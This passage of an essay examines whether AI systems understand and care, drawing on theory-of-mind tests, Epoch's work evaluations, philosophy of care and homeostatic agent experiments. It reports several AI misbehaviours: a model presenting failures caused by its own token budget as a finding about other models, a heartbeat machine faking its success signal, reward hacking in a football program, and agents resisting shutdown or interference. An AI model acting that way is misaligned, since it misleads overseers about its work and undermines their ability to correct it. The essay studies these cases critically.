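Advice often depends on what another person believes. If a landlord puts an eviction notice through the wrong door, the tenant won't know to act on it. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can hold mistaken beliefs. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the child has to say what someone who has seen only the label will expect to find inside.

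The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each task consisted of the false-belief story, three close variations in which the person knows the truth, and the same four stories with the contents and label swapped. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. A model that always answered with whatever was on the label would pass the original story but fail the variations. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

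Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, had shown that small changes to the test could make GPT-3.5 fail. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, or said that the person couldn't read. The model still said that she expected chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average score.

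He was right about GPT-3.5, because someone reasoning about what the person could see wouldn't make that mistake. GPT-4 did much better on tasks that included variations, so the failure didn't apply to language models in general. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and both papers are probably in the training data of newer models. To test those models fairly, researchers would need new stories with unpublished changes.

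### Tests based on real work

Work that an organisation needs done is harder to prepare for than a benchmark. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its researchers graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

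Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of those standards in October 2026. They call this a failed task because a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then made the serious mistake of reporting these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when the budget it had set was the cause.

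Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

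Missing the main finding in a set of results is closer to a failure of understanding than getting a formula wrong is. But the grades also reflect taste and persistence, so Claude Fable 5.1 may have understood the data well even though it put too much into a graph in the October test. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre in November, so the results vary a lot by task.

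### Moving the goalposts and training for the test

Defenders of AI complain that whenever a machine passes a test, critics decide that the test never measured understanding. Critics reply that developers train their systems for the tests, so passing is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

The complaint about critics is partly fair. Few people in 2012 would have guessed that a machine could resolve "it" in the suitcase sentence without common sense, and many lost interest in the test once machines could pass it. But people can have good reasons to change their minds about a test. If a system passed by using word associations, that shows the test can be passed without common sense.

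Critics can fairly be judged by whether they said beforehand what passing a test would mean. ARC Prize had said at launch that beating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. It had also expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, and it acknowledged that Astra had proved this wrong. Marcus predicted that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and Hong and colleagues found such problems the next month. Searle, by contrast, never accepted that any test of behaviour could show understanding.

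The charge of training for tests is also partly right. Hong and colleagues compare some AI systems to a student whose teachers drill them for a college entrance exam. Even where the questions stay secret, developers can train for the format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It did not train on the test games, and had to record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it played. But its designers built it for these competitions, and one version they entered used weights from extra reinforcement learning. The system learned the rules of unfamiliar games, but we can't tell from the score how it would do at anything else.

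A test result can still be informative when a model has trained for the test, just as an exam result can when a student has revised, but its value depends on whether the ability carries over to tasks that the training didn't cover. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had similar benchmark results but were 17 points apart on Epoch's work, which suggests that the ability carries over better for some models than for others.

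Unsolved problems avoid the worry about memorised answers. Faisal mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. No training text could have contained that proof, so AI systems do more than repeat what they have read. But mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly, and they can check each step of a proof. By contrast, a tenant who writes about an eviction may leave out the most important fact, and part of understanding the problem is noticing that it is missing.

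## What would it take to care, beyond pursuing a goal?

Spivak imagines putting a computer in charge of a patient and telling it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The patient begins to die, so the computer sets up a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat. Unless someone has ruled this out, the computer has succeeded. Anyone who cared about the patient would realise the sound no longer had anything to do with the patient's life and rush to find out what was wrong.

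The computer could have done this without misunderstanding anything. A current language model can distinguish a pulse from a recording of one, and could write an accurate account of the death while the recording played. The patient's condition affected what the computer did only through the sound. Better understanding could even make things worse by helping the computer fake the signal more convincingly.

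We could give it a better target by adding breathing and blood pressure and forbidding recordings. Each addition would close a loophole, and for a machine with few options that might be enough. But people who work to targets find loopholes too. A hospital can meet its emergency department's waiting-time limit by leaving patients outside in ambulances. In Spivak's view, a carer's objective is also imperfect, but the carer notices when it has stopped serving the patient.

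Spivak admits, "I don't yet have a theory of care", but he provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and trying to stay faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". Someone who cares tries to find out how the thing is actually doing, and may learn that they were wrong about it, were measuring the wrong thing or need a different goal.

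He can't specify what the wanting would involve. He thinks an AI system that looks after the servers it runs on would need to do more than track their health, however accurately. Something would have to make it want the servers to be all right, so that a fault bothered it, much as people who avoid a serious problem for too long wake up at night in a cold sweat. Fixing the fault would also have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. The heartbeat machine, by contrast, had an easier way to satisfy its instructions than saving the patient.

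### Identifying with a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt began with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. For Frankfurt, to care about something is to identify with one's desire for it over time, wanting the desire to last and regarding its fading as a loss. Caring therefore can't be momentary, as a desire can. We also can't simply choose what to care about. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) cites Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther, whose "Here I stand, I can do no other" shows how deep care can compel someone to act against convention and calculation.

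A friend of the tenant facing eviction would wonder the next morning how the hearing had gone, but a chatbot normally wouldn't. Spivak notices this difference in his own work with language models. If he gives up on a session, the project stays on his mind and often draws him back, whereas the model returns only if he calls it. Developers can partly fix this with memory and reminders, but a reminder only brings the task back. On Frankfurt's account, caring would also require the system to have some attitude to its own goals, so that it would mind losing them. But safety researchers would worry about a machine that resisted changes to its goals, even if the goals were kind.

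### Care as mattering

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger used "care" (*Sorge*) for something more basic than affection. He thought things matter to people because they find themselves in a life they didn't choose, busy with whatever is in front of them and heading towards what they might become. The date on an eviction notice matters to a tenant because it affects where they will sleep, whether their children will have to change schools, and what kind of parent they take themselves to be. Rousse quotes two nurses, Patricia Benner and Judith Wrubel, for whom caring means that "persons, events, projects, and things matter to people".

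*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that an AI model has no care in Heidegger's sense because it doesn't face death, and therefore has no standpoint from which to challenge its objectives. The paper offers this to explain what kind of thing is prone to such failures, not to compete with technical explanations such as a badly specified objective. The technical explanation covers what went wrong with the heartbeat machine, and Heidegger's account adds a reason to expect that the next objective will go wrong too.

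People who start from Heidegger reach different conclusions about machines. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) agrees that computers are indifferent to the world, but suggests that developers might eventually produce computers that care by selecting models over many generations for how well they heed time and limits. People also dispute whether anything could matter to a system without a living body.

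### Caring for another person

In the ethics of care, which the philosopher Nel Noddings helped to found, caring is a relation between two people. The carer attends closely to the other person's situation and is moved to act for that person's sake. The relation is complete only when the other person recognises the care and responds to it. A tenant who feels comforted by a chatbot may supply that response, but the response can't make up for any lack of attention or motive in the chatbot.

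*AI Doesn't Care*, from Ethics of Care, describes Vanessa Nurock's distinction between "taking care of" someone, which machines can partly do, and "caring about" them, which involves empathy, moral imagination and vulnerability. Nurock's example is Meyko, a robot that reminds children to take their medicine. A child who takes it to please Meyko is treating a program as if it had feelings. Nurock also holds that machines cannot have the capacities that caring about someone involves. The Meyko example doesn't show that this is true of every possible machine, but the distinction is useful whether or not it is.

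As Rousse summarises Alison Gopnik's work, a good caregiver supports the other person's developing agency and doesn't aim at a fixed result. Parents do a great deal for a child without having decided what adult the child should become. If the tenant would rather move in with a sister than fight the case, someone who cared in this way would help with the move, while a system whose objective was to prevent evictions might keep pressing them to go to court.

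### Care defined by what it does

For a functionalist, caring about someone means having a stable, far-reaching motivation directed at their good. The motivation is stable if it survives obstacles, changes of wording and the absence of observers. It is far-reaching if it affects what the system notices, what it will give up and how it acts in situations nobody planned for. The heartbeat machine's motivation might have been very stable, but it was directed at a sound rather than at anyone's good.

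A short period of good behaviour can't establish that a system has such a motivation, because many different aims would produce the same behaviour. The system's internal organisation may also matter. *Desire homuncularism* proposes that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones, and that systems such as the Go program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, seem to lack this structure. On this view, a system could pursue a goal very skilfully and still not "really care" about it.

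Spivak seems to want more than the functional view offers, because he says that tracking the servers isn't enough. But he describes the missing part in functional terms too, though incompletely. He says it holds the system's attention, and the easiest way to stop it is to mend the server. Someone who thinks caring requires feeling would object that such a machine still wouldn't mind if the servers failed. Nurock's and Noddings's accounts are harder to put in functional terms because they also involve vulnerability and a relationship.

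### Care isn't the same as goodness

Rousse points out that caring, in the broad sense of things mattering to someone, is morally neutral. Drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. Rousse thinks ethical care must also respect constraints such as accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. So a machine that cared about something might not care about people or treat them well. The landlord's AI agent that wrote to Laura Mack, for example, could have cared deeply about the landlord's income without caring about her.

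Care can also fail because the carer has misunderstood the problem. Spivak says that people whose care is based on a false understanding of its object can't bring about what they want, because the object keeps failing to improve. A friend who cares about the tenant but thinks the notice can be safely ignored may cause the tenant to lose their home. So a person can understand a problem without caring about it, but their care won't do any good unless they have some understanding of the problem.

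### "Computers don't give a damn"

John Haugeland thought that understanding language in turn requires caring. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, repeats one of Haugeland's examples. A friend of his had a pet white rat that followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, the rat ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded.

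The story is funny mainly because she was embarrassed. Translating it into German means choosing among words for "sheepish" that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that only someone who appreciated the embarrassment could choose correctly. He argued that this took a being whose sense of self matters to it and can be awkwardly compromised. Computers had no such sense of self. He also didn't think engineers could leave such cases for later, because ordinary conversation is full of them.

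He considered three other things a reader needs, which Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, sets out:

- a consistent way of interpreting the whole of what someone says and does;
- common sense, as in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", where "it" means the raincoat;
- a sense of the situation, such as a reader of detective stories needs to tell which details may turn out to matter.

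Lemelin accepts that language models now appear to meet all three, and reports that ChatGPT readily explained why the raincoat was the wet thing. A current chatbot can also explain why the rat story is funny and choose a German word for "bashful" or "embarrassed". This proves little by itself, because the story has been in print for decades and philosophers have discussed it, but chatbots can also explain embarrassing stories that someone has just made up.

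Haugeland's prediction about performance was wrong. By his own test, a system understands a text if reading it enables the system to answer the questions that competent readers could answer. A chatbot can answer questions about the rat, the jeans and the applause, although nobody has shown that it has a self it can be embarrassed about.

The best defence of Haugeland is that the answer did draw on human concern, though the model may have had none of its own. Millions of people have felt embarrassed and written about it, and a model trained on what they wrote can learn when people feel that way and what they do about it. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, makes a similar point about language models, which are "handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of human text. If so, a system can answer questions about such stories without having a stake in anything,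 although the stories wouldn't exist unless somebody had one.

This is a plausible explanation of how models do so well, but it gives up Haugeland's claim about each reader. It also suggests looking for failures in stories about invented societies, such as one where it is shameful to be seen carrying an umbrella. A model that can follow a subtle scene set there is doing more than recalling reports of familiar embarrassments. It may still be relying on what people wrote about shame in general, but a human reader relies on past experience too.

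Lemelin defends the stronger claim that models don't understand at all. He says many people hold an "additive" view, which expects understanding to come from adding parameters, data or modules, or from putting a sense of self on top of the existing machinery. He thinks caring is transformative, meaning that it changes what the other abilities are, so a person's reading and a model's text processing differ in kind even when their outputs match. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes the nature of human perception rather than just adding to what animals have.

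If Lemelin is right, more computation can't produce understanding unless it also produces a being for whom things matter. But his defense of Haugeland has a weakness, because no answer a model gives could count against it. Lemelin cites as evidence models' indifference to the stakes of what they write. That indifference is a reason to think they don't care, but it supports the claim that they don't understand only if we already accept that understanding requires caring, which is what Haugeland's examples were supposed to show.

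Haugeland later put more weight on responsibility. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he argued that a thought can be about something only if it can be wrong about it. In science, his example, researchers put their theories at risk by testing them. Someone who didn't give a damn when a result contradicted a theory couldn't be a scientist, and scientists must sometimes be prepared to abandon the whole theory. He was "quite confident" that computational machines couldn't take such responsibility, although he thought Searle's Chinese room argument was irrelevant.

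When GPT-6 Astra reported failures caused by its own token budget as a key finding about other models, it treated a suspicious result like any other. A researcher who cared about the truth would probably have checked. But careless people make the same mistake. And if a system stopped making it after being trained to check suspicious results, we still wouldn't know whether it had started to care or had learned a better habit.

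### Calculation, reckoning and judgment

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a related distinction between calculation and judgment in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that a computer could decide, in the sense of calculating an answer from given criteria by following rules, but that choosing required judgment, which draws on values and on experience of human life.

His objection was partly moral, so better performance wouldn't answer it. *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden on his view that using a computer for work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" is "simply obscene". One can agree that people deserve human carers without ruling out that a machine could ever care. One can also doubt the moral claim in some cases, such as when the only alternative to a machine is nobody.

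The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of thinking, reckoning and judgment. His talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, whether they work by explicit rules or by machine learning. Judgment, as Mitchell quotes him, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and suited to the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent, since Smith thought a system must care about the difference between how things seem and how they are.

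Working out the tenant's last day to reply to the notice is reckoning. Advising them whether to fight a case they might win takes judgment, when fighting it would mean months of worry and perhaps losing a reference from the landlord. A chatbot can write a sensible paragraph about that choice too, but Smith would object that nothing holds the chatbot to the world the paragraph describes. He wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to deal with this, and Mitchell thinks that is still true.

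Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would come to expect less judgment from one another. To guard against the first, we would need to know which tasks require judgment, which is hard to tell in advance because tasks tend to look like reckoning once a machine does them well. People also often fall short of Smith's ideal. An exhausted adviser with 40 cases may follow a checklist, and a machine that reckons well could give the tenant better advice. But the adviser can still be ashamed of having missed something and go back to the case.

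### From rewards towards caregiving

Developers can't yet build care to a specification, but Christian (2025) finds that their methods for getting AI systems to do what people want have come to resemble caregiving in some ways. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* traces these methods from code to rewards to demonstrations to preferences.

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function $R$, which gives a number for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The system learns a way of acting that makes the expected total as large as possible:

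$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer is like a manager whose subordinate may exploit the incentives the manager sets. In the 1990s, two graduate students gave a football-playing program a fraction of a goal's reward for taking possession of the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, which counted as taking possession many times a second. If each touch had been worth a hundredth of a goal, 200 touches would have been worth two goals.

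Children do this too. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and found that she was making him drink a lot of water. The program's only aim was the reward, whereas parents, as Christian observes, use rewards as a tactic within a relationship that has wider aims.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what a person does, infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing, and adopts it. Researchers at Stanford used this method to teach a model helicopter stunts that they could demonstrate but not describe in numbers. Christian compares it to an apprentice learning from a teacher, and to 18-month-olds who help open a door when they see an adult with full hands. Taking on someone else's goals is only part of caring for them. The method is limited to what a person can demonstrate, and a system using it would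 infer that a compulsive gambler wanted help with gambling.

Learning from human feedback needs only someone who can recognise a good result. In a 2017 experiment, people who couldn't have demonstrated a backflip watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made over about an hour, the robot could do it. For chatbots, a reward model usually gives each reply a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

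$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Christian says that training on such scores gives people what a focus group would approve of most, which is less specific to the individual than what an apprentice learns by paying attention to one teacher.

A rater who compares two replies to the tenant usually doesn't learn whether the tenant kept the flat. The scores can reflect what happens to people only as far as the rater can guess it from the replies, which is the same weakness the heartbeat machine has. Developers could reduce this weakness by collecting outcomes months later, or by having a system treat its reward as an uncertain guess about what a person needs and keep checking that guess. Either change would bring the system closer to Spivak's definition, though it would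 not supply the wanting that he can't specify.

Winograd (2025), in *What's up with AI*, is sceptical of any method that begins by writing down human values. He thinks people who talk about values are tempted to believe that they can state what matters once and for all and then optimise for it. He told The Almanac that he stopped assuming he was modelling human thought and turned to what helps people who use computers, what hurts them and what matters to them. His slides list proposed differences between people and computers, including consciousness, understanding and intentionality, and he adds care to the list.

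Christian thinks real care also requires accepting people as they are and helping them to need less care. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", a machine feeds, houses and medicates everyone, but leaves them unable to look after themselves or one another. Rousse fears a similar effect from current AI systems, which he says mostly "cater" to people by giving them whatever they ask for. If a chatbot drafts every difficult letter, its users may lose practice at working out what they want to say and standing by it.

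Caring for someone sometimes requires refusing a request, and Christian considers several reasons a parent might do so. Parents may have aims of their own, such as keeping a child away from an electric socket. They may be acting for the adult the child will become, or for a deeper wish that conflicts with the child's immediate one. Or they may know something about what is good for the child, whatever the child wants. Language models already refuse to help build bombs, but that mostly protects other people. It is harder to know when to refuse someone for their own sake without simply overruling them. A reward model trained on which reply people prefer provides little guidance when the right reply is one the person won't like.

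## Does caring require a living body with something to lose?

Some philosophers and scientists think nothing matters to a computer, however well it answers, because it has no bodily needs and nothing to lose. A friend who helps a tenant facing eviction needs somewhere to sleep, just as the tenant does. A chatbot has no such need, and it loses nothing if its advice is bad.

### The argument from life

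Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism has to keep itself going, or it dies.
2. This makes some things good for it and others bad.
3. Concern grows out of this, first for itself and later for others.
4. Present computers don't have to keep themselves going.
5. So nothing matters to them.

Lacking a living body's needs would prevent machines from caring only if caring can't arise without those needs. If need is just how animals came to care, machines might come to care in some other way.

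The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a version of the argument in the 1960s. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism lasts only by constantly taking in new matter and energy: "to be going is its very existence". Evan Thompson developed the idea within the enactive tradition, which holds that living things give their surroundings significance through what they do. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because its metabolism needs it. Daniel Dennett portrayed Thompson as a revolutionary for such views, but Thompson (2012) replied that the label no longer fitted because cognitive science by then contained many competing perspectives.

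In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) thinks emotions feel good or bad, in a way that seeing a chair does not, because the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to keep the body within safe limits. Cells also keep themselves alive by continually rebuilding their own parts. A computer doesn't make itself, just as a car factory makes cars but not itself. Seth concludes that if he is right, only a machine that is in some sense alive could be conscious, though it might not have to be carbon-based.

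Seth's argument is about consciousness, so it counts against caring machines only if caring requires feeling. Someone with a functional account of caring could accept his argument and still think that an unconscious machine might care.

### Machines that regulate themselves

If computers lack concern because they have no needs, engineers could try giving them needs. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation. They based this on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their internal conditions within the limits they need to survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense threats to its existence would need something like feelings to guide it.

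Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a simple version in software. A small neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and at regular intervals it could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit it classified as 5 or above raised its learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts after each example, and ingesting a lower one reduced that rate. It chose by checking which rate would have worked better on recent examples.

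The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every image of a 0 might now count as a 9. With no swaps, the self-regulating network did slightly worse than one with a fixed learning rate. With a swap every 100 examples, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. But when stable periods returned, it tended to keep its learning rate high, which may have hurt its accuracy.

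This is good evidence that a network can adapt better by regulating its own ability to learn, but poor evidence that anything mattered to the network. Engineers already use methods that adjust learning automatically, and few people would say these give a network something to lose. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with such methods.

A later project, *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), went further by giving a simulated agent a mortal body, one that steadily wears out and can't recover. It studied how the agent learned to use language through social exchanges with consequences. The body has only one dimension, and the project tested a single configuration. It leaves open whether such an agent really makes sense of anything.

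### From self-maintenance to helping

A machine that looks after itself might still be indifferent to everyone else. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest how its concern could extend to others. An agent that can die does best in the long run by keeping many options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so keeping them well often benefits the agent. It may also come to treat others as part of itself if they coordinate with it reliably.

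In one simulation, an agent seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states. When its designers included a pet's states as well as the agent's own in its model of the world, the agent gave up some of its freedom so that the pet could move about more, although nobody had told it to help.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested more directly whether self-regulation leads to helping. They drew on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who can only wait. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step unless the agent is fed.

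The agent with the food earns a reward whenever its "drive", a measure of need, goes down. An agent that regulated only its own energy hardly ever passed food, and being able to see that its partner was hungry made no difference. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the agent's combined drive by about 1.5, but would not lower it at all if the partner's drive were left out of the calculation.

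Agents that had this connection but couldn't see their partner's energy seemed to help by passing far more food than necessary. Those that could also see it were better at passing food when the partner was hungry. In another version, an agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, and it did so by learning how its own energy showed. Runs in one such world lasted about 342 steps on average when the agent could only read its partner's need, and about 2,812 when that need also affected its own drive. In these agents, detecting a partner's hunger was therefore separate from being motivated to relieve it.

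The experiment only partly tests whether mortality leads to concern. In the simplest world, a run ended for both agents if either stayed hungry for ten steps, so the agent with the food had a reason to keep its partner alive. But it earned rewards only for reductions in drive. Apart from a small discount on later rewards, these add up to the difference between its drive at the start and at the end, so living longer earned it nothing extra. An agent that valued survival might have learned to share without the added term.

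It is also doubtful whether the agents that shared really cared. Their partner's hunger affected them through a number they could not fake. If they could have faked it, they might have done what the heartbeat machine did.

### Care as the range of what a system tries to improve

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) propose a measure of care that applies to both animals and machines. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be for a system, and care as concern for closing that gap. How much a system can care depends on the range of states, across space and time, that cause it stress and that it works to change.

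A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns, but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work for things they won't live to see. On this account, it doesn't matter what a system is made of or whether it evolved or was built.

The group thinks concern can widen when a system starts responding to others' stress as it does to its own. Some neighbouring cells in the body share signals directly, so a cell can't distinguish its own injury signals from its neighbour's. They cooperate because, in effect, they have become parts of a larger self. Yoshida and Man's added term works in much the same way.

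Doctor and colleagues compare stress to the loss functions that developers use to train AI systems. This comparison gives only limited support to the idea that a language model cares about a tenant's problem. The loss in pretraining measures how badly the model predicts text, so if it is a kind of stress, it is stress about words rather than about the tenant. And by the time the tenant's message arrives, training is over, so the model has no loss to reduce.

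A being can have a wide range of concern without being kind. Doctor and colleagues contrast the bodhisattva, who in Buddhism vows to help all beings, with Māra, a demon who wants to keep all beings from awakening. Māra's concern covers all beings too, but Doctor and colleagues suggest that the bodhisattva's range is still greater, because keeping things as they are takes less attention and effort than helping everyone flourish. This isn't obvious, since a jailer has to respond to every new escape plan. Range of concern is useful for comparing how much different systems try to change, but a separate test is needed to tell whether they are trying to change things for the better.

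### Compassion learned from other people

The psychologist M. J. Crockett (2026), in *What AI Can't Know*, argues that compassion can't be programmed, because people develop ethical wisdom through their bodies and relationships, "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett describes lying under aspens with the Buddhist teacher Roshi Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax's heart surgery. For weeks afterwards, Crockett worried about having been too distracted during what might have been their last moments together.

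Some Buddhist teachers are having companies build digital avatars of them. An avatar could quote scripture at any hour, forever, but as Crockett writes, "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot." The afternoon mattered partly because Halifax might die, a possibility that a student of an avatar would never have to face.

This is a convincing description of how people learn compassion, and a good reason not to replace teachers with avatars. It is less convincing as a limit on what machines could ever learn. Developers train a language model on what people have written and on how people respond to the model, rather than writing its conduct line by line. That is a much thinner relationship than the one between Crockett and Halifax. But to rule out compassion in machines, we would need to know that touch and mortality are part of compassion itself, not just part of how people develop it.

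### The functionalist replies

Few functionalists would dispute that organisms have to keep themselves alive, or that this makes food good for them and poison bad. But they think concern can also come from other sources. On their view, a system with a stable, far-reaching motivation to help the tenant cares about the tenant, whether or not the system is alive.

People who think caring doesn't require a living body often cite Pylyshyn's thought experiment, in which chips gradually replace a person's brain cells. It seems strange to say that someone who went on behaving exactly as before would gradually stop caring. Seth, following Ned Block, replies that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove, since a change of material might change experience. He also doubts that chips could do the same job as brain cells. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical messengers, spreads freely through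 cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places.

Seth has a good case that copying a brain in silicon would be extremely hard, but a machine might not need to copy a brain to care. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it isn't always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, the claim that computers have no stake in anything may be true only of the ones people build today.

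Today's language models do seem to have nothing to lose. Their developers can restart them and keep copies, so a broken server need not destroy a model. One reply is that training gives models a kind of stake, because it selects among possible systems much as evolution selects among organisms. Man and colleagues reject a similar idea about earlier simulations, in which a designer's scoring rule removed agents from a population. They object that the simulated agents had no awareness of this selection.

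But animals aren't aware of natural selection either. It left them with hunger, fear and affection, which move them to act. Spivak calls our bodies "an active record of who died and who thrived", and points out that organisms with signals that were wrong or easy to ignore didn't last. Whether a model cares therefore depends on what training leaves in it. Evolution favoured organisms that kept themselves and their offspring alive, whereas developers reward models for predicting text and for replies that people like. These rewards give a model little reason to value its own survival, but they don't rule out concern for others.

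People can also keep caring about others when self-preservation no longer has much to do with it. A woman with a few days to live can still care whether her grandson keeps his flat. She has something to lose in that his eviction would grieve her, but that is part of caring about him, not a bodily need that explains it. A defender of the argument from life could point out that she learned to care during a life full of needs, but this doesn't show that everything that cares must start that way.

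### A machine that guards itself first

Giving machines something to lose could make them dangerous. Man and colleagues raise this concern about robots built for self-preservation, and mention a proposal to give such robots more feelings so that they can understand the self-interest of others. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that this understanding wouldn't be enough to remove the danger. Even their sharing agent gave its partner's need half the weight of its own. If both were hungry, eating would lower the agent's drive by about 2.9 and sharing by only 1.5, so feeding itself would be its best choice at that moment.

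Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but they argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable machine might accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. This is possible, but people share a fear of death and still fight one another.

A machine may also resist interference without valuing its own survival. *SurvAIval* (2026) put AI agents in pairs of scenarios that called for the same decision but differed in who or what would be harmed. The agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, and resisted more when other people would be harmed. An apparent will to survive may therefore be an effort to protect a task or somebody else, and a machine built without a drive to survive might still be hard to switch off.

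### What more computing power would change

If the argument from life is right, more computing power does nothing to make a machine care. A bigger data centre does more calculations, but it doesn't rebuild itself, and the models running on it have no more need to stay alive than before. Seth says in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In his earlier paper, he calls it implausible that consciousness will simply emerge as AI gets smarter.

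That paper also discusses Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", which can't be separated from the hardware that carries it out. Ordinary computers instead use energy to correct errors, so that the same program gives the same result on different machines and can outlast any of them. Building more of these computers doesn't bring their programs closer to having a body they could lose.

On the functionalist view, more computing power could contribute to caring, but only if it produced the right organisation. Yoshida and Man trained agents for 25,000 steps in their simplest world and 20 million in their most complex one. Neither amount of training made agents help a partner whose needs weren't connected to their own, but adding a single term did. A much more capable learner might work out that a partner it rescues today could rescue it tomorrow, but that would give it no reason to help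 a tenant who has nothing to offer in return.

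## Which tests of concern have been proposed, and what do they show?

Yoshida and Man could tell whether a partner's hunger motivated their agents, because they wrote the reward and knew whether it included the partner's need. Nobody has written a term like that into a language model, so researchers have to test for concern in other ways. Some ask people whether a reply feels caring. Others study the advice a model gives, its reasons, the tasks it chooses, or what it does when finishing a job would hurt someone.

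If caring requires feeling, none of these tests could show that a machine cares. They are more useful on the functional account, which treats caring as a stable, far-reaching motivation to help someone, because such a motivation should affect behavior.

### Whether people feel cared for

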